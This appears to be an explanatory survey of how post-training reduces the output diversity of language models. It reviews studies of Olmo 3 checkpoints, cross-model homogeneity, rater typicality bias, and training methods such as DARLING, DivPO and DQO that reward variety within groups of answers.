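Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't include any variety lost at that stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) started from the base model, which has only learned to predict text. They tested 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, from Olmo 3, an open family whose developers release a checkpoint from every stage.

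The checkpoints belong to three lines of training:

- *Think* models reason at length before answering. They went through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.
- *Instruct* models answer directly. Their supervised stage started from the fine-tuned Think model and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. They then went through DPO and reinforcement learning as well.
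- *RL-Zero* models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

None of these training stages is RLHF in the strict sense. The reinforcement learning stage used a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty and rewarded answers that passed an automatic check. DPO is the closest because it trains on comparisons, but GPT models judged some of the pairs.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested opinions. For Think models, they measured only the final answer, not the reasoning. The table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

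| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Most of the loss in the first two lines came before reinforcement learning. That final stage restored a little variety to the Think models, even though its reward scored each answer separately. The effect of reinforcement learning also varied greatly by task. In the Instruct line, it removed 37 per cent of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

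The RL-Zero figure is weaker evidence than it seems that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because these models also improved much less. They solved 50 to 61 per cent of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think. In story writing they kept almost all of the base model's diversity, but a GPT-4.1-mini judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Nothing in their training rewarded good stories, so these results are weak evidence of what a strong reward for storytelling would do.

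The reward affected how much variety the RL-Zero models kept. Those trained to follow checkable instructions kept 99 per cent on average, and those trained on code that had to pass tests kept 88 per cent. Models seem to lose more variety when success is defined more narrowly.

For the stories, the change in variety depends on how it is measured. Between the base model and the finished Think model, embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while the n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that trained models express similar content in varied words. Part of the rise may be because base models tend to repeat the same few sentences, which lowers their n-gram scores. The Vendi score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet the judge preferred the finished model's stories in over 97 per cent of comparisons.

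Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, to see whether the reasoning format was making their answers less varied. Diversity hardly changed, so the format explains little of the loss of variety. Stories became slightly more varied, with embedding distance rising by 0.046. Accuracy fell by 18 per cent on GSM8K and 32 per cent on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

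### Variety among good answers

Some of the variety that training removes is mistakes. A base model that solves a problem half the time gives about eight wrong answers in sixteen, and those can be wrong in many different ways. To separate the loss of wrong answers from a loss of variety among correct ones, Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct answers alone, on six tasks where a program can check the result.

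When Karouzos and colleagues removed the wrong answers, 83 per cent of the loss of variety remained on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions about format. The figure was between 57 and 64 per cent for mathematics, 38 per cent for one set of programming problems and less than 10 per cent for another, HumanEval. The HumanEval figure probably understates the narrowing because it comes from sentence embeddings. When the researchers compared the structure of the programs instead, Think's correct solutions were noticeably alike.

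On GSM8K, the base model's correct answers had a Vendi score of about 1.7, and those of the finished models scored between 1.3 and 1.6. The base model had only eight or nine correct answers out of 16, while Think had about 15. More answers tend to raise the score when their average similarity stays the same, so these scores somewhat understate the loss of variety.

There is also evidence in the other direction. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Shypula and colleagues (2025) found that preference-tuned models retain higher diversity among high-quality outputs. This can hold even if a model's correct answers resemble each other more. Suppose that in 16 attempts a base model gives two different good answers, while a tuned model gives 14 good answers that fall into five kinds. The tuned model's good answers are more alike on average, but the user gets five kinds of good answer instead of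 two. The better measure depends on whether someone wants to know how repetitive a model is or how many good ideas a fixed number of samples will contain.

Sampling several answers helps less when the answers repeat each other. On a set of algebra problems, the RL-Zero model and the Think model answering without reasoning each solved about 49 per cent. Majority voting raised RL-Zero's score by 15 points and Think's by 7, and RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as diverse. On GSM8K, majority voting over 16 answers raised the base model's score by 24 points and Think's by 0.4, but this comparison exaggerates the effect because Think already scored 93 per cent and could gain at most 7 points.

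### Narrow training data

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the examples in the training data, so its optimum reproduces their spread, whereas a per-answer reward does not depend on variety. If fine-tuning narrows a model, the most likely reason is that the examples are less varied than the base model's own output. Karouzos and colleagues give this explanation for the large drop in the Think line, whose examples came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line's second round of supervised training used more sources and recovered a median of 40 per cent of the lost diversity.

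In the abstract, Karouzos and colleagues go further and write that data composition determines the collapse. The experiment can't separate composition from the other differences between the lines. Instruct's examples also included calls to software functions and left out the reasoning, and its supervised stage retrained a model that had already lost variety. No run changed only the number of models that wrote the examples. The two lines also ended at nearly the same level, 38 and 34 per cent. In their discussion, Karouzos and colleagues write more cautiously that data composition affects when and how sharply diversity falls, but not its final level.

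Even if the data caused the loss of variety in Olmo 3's supervised stage, the original cause may be reinforcement learning, because some of that data came from models trained with it. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and the Instruct examples came partly from GPT-4, which OpenAI trained with RLHF.

Random numbers are a cleaner test, because no number should get a higher reward than another. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* repeated janus's test on text-davinci-003, the RLHF model, and the preference for 97 did not appear. The test also included prompts that imitated a Python session and a command line, each about to print a random number. Across the four prompts compared, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the tuned ones. The post argues that this is evidence against the explanation that text-davinci-002 became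 narrow by copying the outputs of RLHF models, since text-davinci-003 did not have the same fault.

The result fits the formula for the optimum, which keeps the reference model's proportions when rewards are equal. It doesn't carry over easily to requests where some answers score slightly better than others. Readers also pointed out that the test initially used davinci as the base model, although both tuned models came from code-davinci-002. With the correct base model, the base no longer clearly had the lowest entropy on any prompt.

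One commenter objected that entropy measured one word at a time can miss repetition that any reader would notice, such as every story ending with a wedding party. The commenter also found text-davinci-003's poetry much more uniform than text-davinci-002's. The post also describes an attempt to use embeddings, abandoned because similar completions came out far apart. It acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed lower entropy after RLHF, so the post's evidence is best read as a counterexample to the idea that RLHF always makes a model's output less varied.

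### Repetition within and between models

In a larger survey of finished models, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and studied how language models answered them. When one model answered the same request many times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Different models also gave similar answers. For each request, Jiang and colleagues pooled 50 answers from each of 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar. Those 50 came from about eight models on average. If the models' answers had been fully distinct from each other, all 50 would have come from one model.

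In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time and reported that the answers formed just two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer and colleagues dispute that description. They collected 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers and weavers in 13.6 per cent, alongside sculptors, pickpockets, fires and many rarer comparisons. They applied the same labelling to 2,150 answers from the original study that Jiang and colleagues had shared. Rivers appeared in 90.2 per cent, thieves in 4.5 per cent and weaving in only 3.3 per cent. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so the example favoured the original claim.

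The correction removes the second cluster, but the models' answers still don't look varied. Much of the long tail in the newer answers came from replies that listed several metaphors. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23 over all 750 answers, and it fell to 1.86 when Schaeffer and colleagues kept only the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor. They say they do not dispute the concentration on rivers.

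Their other main objection is to the baseline Jiang and colleagues used, which was the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts. Its median is about 0.11, and almost any two sensible answers to the same question would be more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter baseline, pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, and found that 20 to 32 per cent of those pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of same-prompt pairs did so, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is roughly two to three times the stricter baseline, but a much smaller difference than the original comparison implied. The stricter baseline also consists of model answers, so it already includes the effect of any style the models share.

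The figure of eight models is also ambiguous. Fifty answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models, so eight lies between complete separation and complete mixing, but closer to separation. The equivalent figure for 25 different people is unknown.

A comparison with human writing could also change how we interpret the river result. The metaphor goes back at least to Heraclitus, and people might choose it nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but they did not use the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

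They also showed how easily an embedding measure can overstate an improvement. Telling a model that it was a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of how many directions the embeddings spread over. The most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48 to about 35 per cent, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, an increase that could be due to chance.

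### A million poems

These studies mostly compare answers to a single prompt. The largest study of repetition across prompts is *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026). It combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects and had each of 19 models write a prompt for every combination. Sixteen open-weight models then wrote about 1.13 million poems in response to these prompts.

The same words recurred whatever the subject. Every model used "light" in more than 40 per cent of its poems, and the smallest Ministral model used it in 65 per cent. Other words and phrases were common in only one model family. Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26 to 53 per cent of their poems, but no other model used it in more than 2 per cent. Ministral models began 16.8 per cent of their poems with "in twilight's hush". Many models also added unrequested titles, and 1,219 poems from 11 models were called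 "The Weight of Light". A measure that compares only answers to the same prompt could miss much of this repetition, as with the heroines' names in the earlier example.

The models were able to use a wide range of rhymes. Even under a strict definition of rhyme, each one rhymed at least 3,794 different words somewhere in its output. But the most common 1 per cent of rhyming pairs made up 31 to 50 per cent of all rhymes, depending on the model, compared with 12 per cent in a collection of 1,442 human poems. Matthews and Hamilton warn that the human collection is far smaller and has a different mix of forms and subjects. The difference in size probably makes the models look more repetitive than they are, because a larger collection contains more rare pairs, so its top 1 per cent includes more pairs and covers more of the rhymes. The human poems also come from published poets, whose range is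 likely to be unusually wide.

Matthews and Hamilton call this pattern laziness and argue that users can get the rarer material by asking for something unusual. The long tail also fits the earlier calculations, in which an answer can keep some probability and still be too rare for most users to see. But all the poems came from fully trained models, so the study doesn't show whether the base models already used "light" as often.

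### Evidence about the missing incentive

A per-answer reward doesn't discourage a model from using "light" in half its poems, but that alone doesn't explain why the model began to favour the word. The cause could also be narrow training examples, a reference model that already favoured the word, or small errors in the reward model. Jiang and colleagues therefore leave the causes open, listing pretraining data, alignment and memorisation among the possibilities.

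The similarity between models is especially hard to explain by the missing incentive. If each model had converged on one metaphor by chance, because nothing penalised repetition, some would use the thief and others the glacier. The river's dominance across 43 models suggests a shared cause, such as human writing, examples copied from the same few models, or raters with similar tastes. Gemma's overuse of "plea" fits the missing incentive better, because other models did not use the word and an ordinary reward would not have penalised Gemma for repeating it.

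In the Olmo results, the same kind of reinforcement learning raised variety slightly in one model line and lowered it in the other. A per-answer reward therefore does not always reduce variety, which is consistent with the algebra.

A direct test would keep the base model, the data and the training method the same, and change only whether an answer's reward depends on the other answers. Kirk and colleagues come closest among these studies, because their RLHF model started from the supervised model it was compared with. But they compared RLHF with no RLHF, and did not test a version of RLHF that penalized answers for repeating one another.

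## What raters and reward models can see of variety

A reward that discourages repetition needs information about the model's other answers. Raters already compare answers, but in the usual setup they see little of this information. Slocum and colleagues trained a small model with DPO and had it write 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. The stories were well formed, but they frequently gave the doctor the same name and relationship to the patient. In two of the samples in the paper, the doctor is Dr. Amelia and the patient is her ailing father. A rater who read only one of these stories would have no reason to object to the name.

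A pairwise label also loses information about the two answers the rater does see. The Bradley-Terry model gives two jokes equal scores when raters split evenly between them, whether everyone finds the jokes about equally funny or half the raters love the first and hate the second while the other half feel the opposite.

### Stories written with AI ideas

In an early experiment on judging creative work piece by piece, Doshi and Hauser (2024, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults on a randomly assigned topic. One group worked alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five.

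Another 600 people read about six stories each, for a total of 3,519 evaluations, or 12 per story. They rated each story's novelty and usefulness before learning anything about the use of AI. Usefulness covered how well the story suited its audience and whether it could become a published book. To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser compared the embedding of each story with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. The table gives the differences from the group that worked alone.

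| | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (scale of 0 to 100) | +0.87 | +0.72 |

The novelty ratings are the most relevant result because they combined judgements of how novel, original and rare a story was, which comes close to measuring variety directly. Readers still gave higher ratings to the AI-assisted groups, whose stories were more alike. They could presumably compare a story only with the few others they were shown and with what they had read elsewhere. A reward model trained on these ratings would score the AI-assisted stories as more original.

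The loss of variety was small. The group that worked alone had an average similarity of about 90, so an increase of 0.87 corresponds to average similarity between pairs of stories rising from roughly 0.81 to 0.83. The assisted groups' stories were also about 5 per cent closer to the AI ideas than those of the group that worked alone, which suggests that the ideas anchored the writers.

The experiment shows that ratings of individual stories can rise while the stories become more alike. It cannot show whether RLHF made the ideas similar, because people wrote the stories and every idea came from GPT-4.

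### Later experiments on AI-assisted writing

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, a paper discussed below, cites a similar result for essays. Padmakumar and He (2024) found that people who wrote with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, produced less varied content.

A modified replication of Doshi and Hauser's experiment did not find the loss of diversity. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) compared 97 stories in the same three conditions. Similarity was 0.49 points lower with one AI idea and 0.36 points lower with five, but neither difference was statistically significant. These figures don't establish that collective diversity increased, as one of the paper's headings claims.

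The small sample probably doesn't explain the whole contrast with the original, because the estimates for one AI idea differ by 1.36 points, about 2.6 times the standard error of that difference. As its title indicates, the replication examined whether diverse AI personas could prevent the loss, so it is better evidence about a remedy than about whether the original result was a fluke. If the remedy works, whether AI assistance causes narrowing depends on which ideas writers receive.

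*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* describes another story-writing experiment, with three ways of dividing the work between a person and an AI. GPT-4o identified which of nine genres each story used. Stories written without AI combined 3.45 genres on average, compared with 4.07 in the group that left most of the creative work to the AI. As the AI's share of the work grew, writers relied less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy, mystery and science fiction.

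A reader of one story can notice that it mixes four genres and may reward it for richness. But if every writer mixed the same four, the collection would have little variety in genre. The average number of genres per story is therefore a poor measure of how much the stories differ from each other.

### Reward models and model judges

Developers use reward models in place of raters during training, so it also matters how these models score answers that people like about equally. Jiang and colleagues tested this as part of their study of open-ended requests. They took 50 requests and collected 25 human labels for each of 750 answers, rated from 1 to 5, and for each of 500 pairs of answers. They then compared the average human judgement with three kinds of automatic score:

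- the scores of six reward models that ranked highly on a standard benchmark;
- the ratings of GPT-4o and Prometheus, an open model built for judging, each with two sets of instructions;
- the likelihood of the answer under 56 language models.

They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the answers in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. For the 750 single answers, the average correlation was 0.33 for reward models, 0.31 for judges and 0.36 for likelihood.

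Jiang and colleagues then repeated the test on answers of similar quality, as measured by their average human ratings. They report that the correlations fell however the similar answers were selected, but their figures are more mixed. The table covers the 40 per cent of answers with the most similar ratings, and its ranges come from different selection methods.

| Score | All answers | Similar answers, chosen across all requests | Similar answers, chosen within each request |
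|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models | 0.33 | 0.10 to 0.16 | 0.28 to 0.33 |
| Model judges | 0.31 | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| Likelihood | 0.36 | 0.15 to 0.27 | 0.34 to 0.43 |

For reward models, the fall in correlation almost disappears when the similar answers are selected within each request. But the correlation is still calculated across all 50 requests together, so it may mostly reflect that some requests received better answers than others. It may therefore be weak evidence of how reward models perform in training, which compares answers to the same request.

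The 500 pairs avoid this problem because both answers in a pair respond to the same request. The average correlation across the six reward models was 0.20 for all pairs and 0.09 for the 60 per cent that annotators most often called similar. Correlations also fell on the 65 per cent of pairs with the most disagreement among annotators, from 0.40 to 0.17 for the best reward model and from 0.24 to 0.03 for GPT-4o judging overall quality.

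Some of this decline would occur even if the models judged similar answers as well as others. When people like two answers almost equally, a model has little difference to predict, and chance has more influence on which one the 25 annotators favour. Suppose the average preferences follow a bell curve and a researcher keeps the 60 per cent of pairs closest to a tie. The spread of preferences then falls by more than half, and a correlation of 0.20 drops to about 0.09 with no change in the model's accuracy. Jiang and colleagues selected pairs by a slightly different rule, so the match with their result is only suggestive.

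They also argue that reward models give clearly different scores to answers people value equally, which would lead training to prefer one of them for no good reason. A rank correlation cannot test this because it ignores the size of the gaps. A direct test would compare the reward gap between answers people rate equally with the gap between answers they rate differently, and divide both by the β used in training.

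The low correlations on all pairs, from 0.05 to 0.40, are stronger evidence of a problem. On open-ended requests, some of these reward models predicted which answer people preferred little better than chance. Training with a low β on such a reward model would concentrate the policy on answers that people do not especially like.

### A preference for familiar text

Likelihood predicted the annotators' choices better than most of the reward models did. On the 500 pairs, its correlation with human preference was between 0.31 and 0.46 for all 56 language models. So annotators tended to prefer the answer a language model was more likely to write. But likely answers may simply be better, and most of these language models had already learned from human preferences or from examples people liked.

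Zhang and colleagues, who introduced a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling in October 2025, argue that raters are biased towards typical text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), they found that annotators tend to favour answers that are more likely under base models, even when the answers are matched on correctness, so the preference can't be explained by likely answers being right more often. But likely text may also be clearer or easier to read, and developers would not want to remove a preference for clarity.

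The effect on training can be worked out by splitting the reward into the answer's real merit, u(x, y), and a bonus for familiarity with weight τ:

r(x, y) = u(x, y) + τ log π₀(y|x).

Putting this into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(1 + τ/β) exp(u(x, y)/β).

Suppose two jokes are equally good, but the reference model tells one of them, the familiar joke, twice as often as the other. With τ = 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, the familiar joke gets an extra reward of 0.069 and wins 51.7 per cent of comparisons. Detecting such a small preference at two standard errors would take over 3,000 comparisons. The optimal policy tells the familiar joke four times as often as the other at β = 0.1, and 2,048 times as often at β = 0.01. Without the bias, the ratio would stay at 2 to 1 for any β.

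This formula makes sense only for answers of similar length. At τ = 0.1, fifty extra tokens, each with a probability of one half, would lower an answer's reward by 3.5 points, and only 3 per cent of raters would then choose it over an equally good shorter one.

Raters' bias toward familiar answers weakens the earlier argument that more labels would let ordinary RLHF keep the reference model's variety. Chance errors shrink as the data grows, but this bias always favours the answer that is already more common, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it. With unlimited labels, the optimal policy would still vary less than the reference model among equally good answers.

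Raters' tendency to prefer likely text could also help explain why models from different companies give the same answers. If the river is the most likely metaphor for time in all their base models, and raters everywhere share this tendency, each company's training would strengthen the same metaphor.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes mode collapse to typicality bias in the data, and not only to the algorithm. In the formula, the bias creates a small gap in reward and a low β magnifies it. Neither the bias nor a low β explains why the Olmo models lost variety during supervised fine-tuning, before they were trained on any comparisons.

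### Taste and noise in disagreement

If the 37 per cent disagreement in HH-RLHF, the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, is the chance that two raters choose different winners, very different groups of raters could produce it:

- Everyone agrees on which answer is better, but each rater misjudges 24.5 per cent of the comparisons.
- Nobody makes mistakes, but every pair divides people 75.5 to 24.5 by taste.
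- Everyone sees the same winner in 26 per cent of the pairs and tosses a coin for the rest.

The difference matters because a low β removes both mistakes and minority tastes. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the 37 per cent figure mostly reflects noise, but it is compatible with any of these cases.

Labels from more people give a more precise estimate of how raters split on a pair of answers, but they do not show why raters disagree. With 25 labels on a pair, the standard error for an even split is about 10 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues interpret the disagreement in their data as differences in individual preference, but they also told annotators to follow their intuition when unsure, so some of it is probably noise.

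Asking the same people again would help. Suppose each rater has a fixed probability p of choosing answer A on a given pair, and judges it afresh each time. Then

chance that two raters disagree − chance that one rater disagrees with their earlier choice = 2 × variance of p across raters.

If raters contradicted themselves 37 per cent of the time, as often as they contradicted each other, the probability p would be the same for everyone, showing no sign of differing tastes. If they contradicted themselves 20 per cent of the time, the variance of p would be 0.085, and raters' probabilities would typically differ from the average by about 29 percentage points. A developer could check this by having raters judge a small sample of the data again once they had forgotten their first choices.

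### Labels that carry more information

The easiest change is to keep ratings that developers often throw away. Jiang and colleagues let annotators mark one answer as much better or slightly better, or say that the two were similar. If half the annotators rate one answer "much better" and half rate the other "much better", that means something different from everyone choosing "similar". Developers can distinguish the two cases if the dataset keeps these ratings.

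Showing raters sets of answers, as a reader of janus's post suggested, would let them see repetition. Doshi and Hauser's readers each read about six stories, which is fairly close to this, but they scored each story separately and the stories came from different groups. A study could test whether people notice the stories' similarity by giving each reader six from one group and asking for a rating of the collection as well.

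The main drawback is reading time, since a rater comparing two sets of four stories has to read eight stories instead of two. Raters can also detect only heavy repetition in small sets. If a model tells one joke 97 per cent of the time, almost any four samples will repeat it. If it gives 5 per cent of its heroines the same name, only 1.4 per cent of sets of four will contain the name twice, although 50,000 of a million readers would see it. To detect repetition across prompts, the developer would also have to build sets from answers to different prompts.

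However, raters may not need to count repetitions themselves. A program can estimate how often a name or a joke recurs, so people are needed mainly to say how much quality they would give up for more variety. The weight λ in the diversity objectives discussed earlier represents this tradeoff. One value of λ might work for a whole class of requests, such as jokes or story ideas, so a developer could estimate it from far fewer sets of answers than the ordinary comparisons needed to train a reward model.

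Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) analysed ordinary reward learning as a form of Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how they fare against all the others. When raters' preferences are pooled this way, a joke that a minority loves can rank below one that most people mildly like. Keeping each rater's labels separate would show which preferences go together, such as that the people who love this joke also love others like it.

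It is difficult to get enough labels from each person. The 2,296 annotators in Jiang and colleagues' study provided 31,250 labels, or about 14 each. It takes about 11 comparisons between a pun and another kind of joke to distinguish someone who chooses the pun 80 per cent of the time from someone who has no preference. That would use most of a person's labels on one preference. Researchers have worked on this problem by grouping people. Jiang and colleagues cite PAL (2024), a framework by Chen and colleagues for learning from varied preferences, and note that many such methods group people by traits chosen in advance, such as demographics, personality or culture.

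A third option is to train the reward model to predict a distribution of scores. Suppose every rater gives one joke a 3 out of 5, while half give another a 5 and half give it a 1. Both jokes average 3, and only the distribution shows that the second would delight some users. Estimating the distribution requires many ratings of each answer. Jiang and colleagues collected 18,750 ratings of 750 answers, an average of 25 each, whereas they describe about three annotators per item as typical of existing datasets.

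A separate distribution of scores for each joke would still not identify the best set to offer. Suppose half the raters love jokes B and C, and the other half love joke D. All three jokes have the same distribution, but offering B and C pleases only half the raters, while offering B and D pleases everyone. The developer also needs to know who gave each score. Each rater or group of raters could then supply one of ROSA's reward functions, which GX-Chen and colleagues wrote by hand in their experiments.

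## Training experiments that reward differences within a group of answers

GRPO already samples several answers to each prompt, so a training program can detect repetition without new human labels. The program can treat eight answers to a request for a joke as the answers eight users would get, and lower the reward of a joke that several of them would get. A small group gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of repetition. If a joke makes up a share p of the policy's answers, on average a share 1 − p of the other answers in its group will differ from it, whatever the group's size.

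Several teams have trained language models since early 2025 with rewards for differences within a group of answers. Their methods vary mainly in how they measure these differences and combine them with quality.

### DARLING

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning, or DARLING, in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They are a different team from the one behind *Beyond Mode Collapse*. DARLING uses a small classifier to label two answers as equivalent in meaning or distinct. The classifier was trained on human judgements collected for NoveltyBench, with one pair of answers for each of 1,000 prompts. On 100 other pairs, its labels matched human judgements 78 per cent of the time, more often than labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini did.

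The program uses these labels to sort a group's answers into clusters. DARLING then multiplies each answer's quality score by its diversity factor, which is the share of the other answers that fall outside its cluster.

Suppose seven answers in a group of eight tell the same joke, with a quality of 1.0, and one tells another joke, with a quality of 0.9. Each copy of the common joke differs from only one of the seven other answers, so its factor is 1/7 and its reward is about 0.14. The rare joke differs from all seven, so its factor is 1 and its reward stays at 0.9. DARLING then subtracts the group's average reward of 0.24, which leaves an advantage of −0.09 for each copy and +0.66 for the rare joke. Ordinary GRPO would give an advantage of +0.38 to each copy and −2.65 to the rare joke.

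The rare joke loses its advantage as it becomes more common. With five copies of the better joke and three of the weaker one, the better joke gets a reward of 0.43 and the weaker one 0.64, so training still favours the weaker joke. With four copies of each, the rewards are 0.57 and 0.51, and training favours the better joke. The policy therefore settles near an even split. But if all eight answers are the same joke, every factor is zero and so is every advantage, which means DARLING can't restore variety once the policy has stopped producing any.

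As with inverse probability scaling, the result depends on where zero falls on the quality scale. If both jokes scored 2 points lower, at −1.0 and −1.1, the common joke's reward would be −0.14 and the rare joke's would be −1.1, so training would suppress the rare joke. Li and colleagues chose multiplication because it needs no weight to balance quality against diversity. They got similar results when they put the two terms on the same scale and added them.

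### What changed when the reward changed

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained two of Meta's Llama models on 10,000 requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They used groups of eight answers, scored quality with a reward model, and set β to 0.001. In the table, the win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length. The creative writing score is an Elo rating based on pairwise comparisons judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The last column is NoveltyBench's count of distinct answers to a prompt.

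| Model | Win rate | Creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before training | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| Llama 8B, DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B, before training | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| Llama 70B, GRPO | 73.3% | 1,261 | 2.31 |
| Llama 70B, DARLING | 80.4% | 1,531 | 4.26 |

This comparison comes close to the direct test that the studies of finished models lacked, because GRPO and DARLING use the same starting model, prompts and quality scores. However, GRPO also divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which DARLING does not, so Li and colleagues also ran GRPO without the division. The 8B model then had a win rate of 52.6 per cent and gave 2.28 distinct answers. Adding the diversity factor alone raised the number of distinct answers to 5.49, but raised the win rate by only 2.6 points. More than half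 of DARLING's gain in win rate over ordinary GRPO came from dropping the division.

Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's scores also weakened the diversity reward. With this division, the diversity factor produced only 3.35 distinct answers. According to the paper, this happens because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies noise when the scores are close together.

NoveltyBench's count of distinct answers is not fully independent of DARLING's training, because both use classifiers trained on the same human judgements. Sample answers also suggest that some of the variety is superficial. When asked to pick a number between 1 and 100, the original 70B model gave 53 four times. The DARLING version gave 53, 73, 67 and 53, and three of the four answers included a claim that the number came from a cryptographically strong random number generator. In another prompt, the user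 asked for one shop to try for a leather wallet and said that no reasoning was needed. The original model answered "Amazon" every time, while the DARLING model gave three different shops across four answers, with a long justification each time. Li and colleagues count different reasons for the same shop as meaningful variety, although this user had said that reasons weren't needed.

DARLING also helped on mathematics, where a correct final answer earned 1 and any other answer earned 0. A different classifier judged whether two solutions used the same strategy. Across four competitions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DARLING solved 26.9 per cent of problems on one attempt, against 23.4 per cent with GRPO. When a problem counted as solved if any of 128 attempts succeeded, the rates were 61.0 and 53.4 per cent. A 14-billion-parameter model gained 10.2 points at 128 attempts. Its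 gain on one attempt is less clear, because the paper's text reports 1.9 points but the full results average out to 3.9. Three of the competitions have only 30 problems each, so a few problems can change these averages noticeably.

### Choosing rare answers for DPO

A developer can also reward rarity by changing which answers DPO compares. When DPO trains on a model's own answers, the developer usually pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, change that choice and leave the rest of DPO alone. Their method, DivPO, works as follows:

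1. Sample a pool of answers to one prompt and score them with a reward model.
2. Form a good pool from the answers near the top of the range of scores and a bad pool from those near the bottom. A threshold ρ sets how much of the range each pool covers.
3. Use the rarest answer in the good pool as the preferred answer and the most common one in the bad pool as the rejected answer.

At ρ = 0, this is the usual method of pairing the best answer with the worst. Rarity can be measured by an answer's probability under the model, by how infrequent its words are, or by another language model's rating.

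Because the threshold is relative to the range of scores, whether a joke counts as good depends on the other answers in the pool. If the pool contains the eight jokes and an answer that scores 0, and ρ is 20 per cent, both the common joke and the rare one count as good, and DivPO prefers the rare one. Without the answer that scores 0, the scores run only from 0.9 to 1.0. The rare joke is at the bottom of that range, so DivPO rejects it in favour of the common one.

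Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO on requests for a random person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the name Astrid more than 10 per cent of the time. Every answer in the correct format earned the same reward, so DivPO favoured rare attributes over common ones. Across 10,000 answers, it raised the share of unique attributes by up to 30 per cent over the original model and 45.6 per cent over DPO. It also distributed the most common names more evenly. For stories, the abstract reports a 74.6 per cent increase in diversity at similar win rates.

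In the DARLING experiments, the 8B model trained with DivPO gave 4.34 distinct answers, about twice as many as with GRPO, but its win rate was lower, at 43.5 per cent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the diversity rule, because DivPO also uses a different training algorithm.

### Measuring a group by its volume

DARLING and DivPO can both treat difference as a property of single answers or pairs. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) measure the spread of the whole group. They convert each answer into an embedding of length 1 and put the similarities between all pairs in a table, L. The determinant of L is the squared volume of the shape the embeddings span. For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 1 for unrelated answers and 0 for copies.

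A single pair of copies makes the determinant of the whole group zero, and its logarithm minus infinity. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues add the identity matrix I, which raises each entry on the table's diagonal by 1. Their method, Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), gives answer i the reward

r(x, yᵢ) + α log [det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I)],

where L₋ᵢ is the table without answer i and α is the weight on diversity. The second term measures how much the answer adds to the group's spread. If the two jokes in the group of eight are unrelated, it is 0.69 for the rare joke and 0.13 for each copy of the common one. At α = 1, the total rewards are 1.59 and 1.13.

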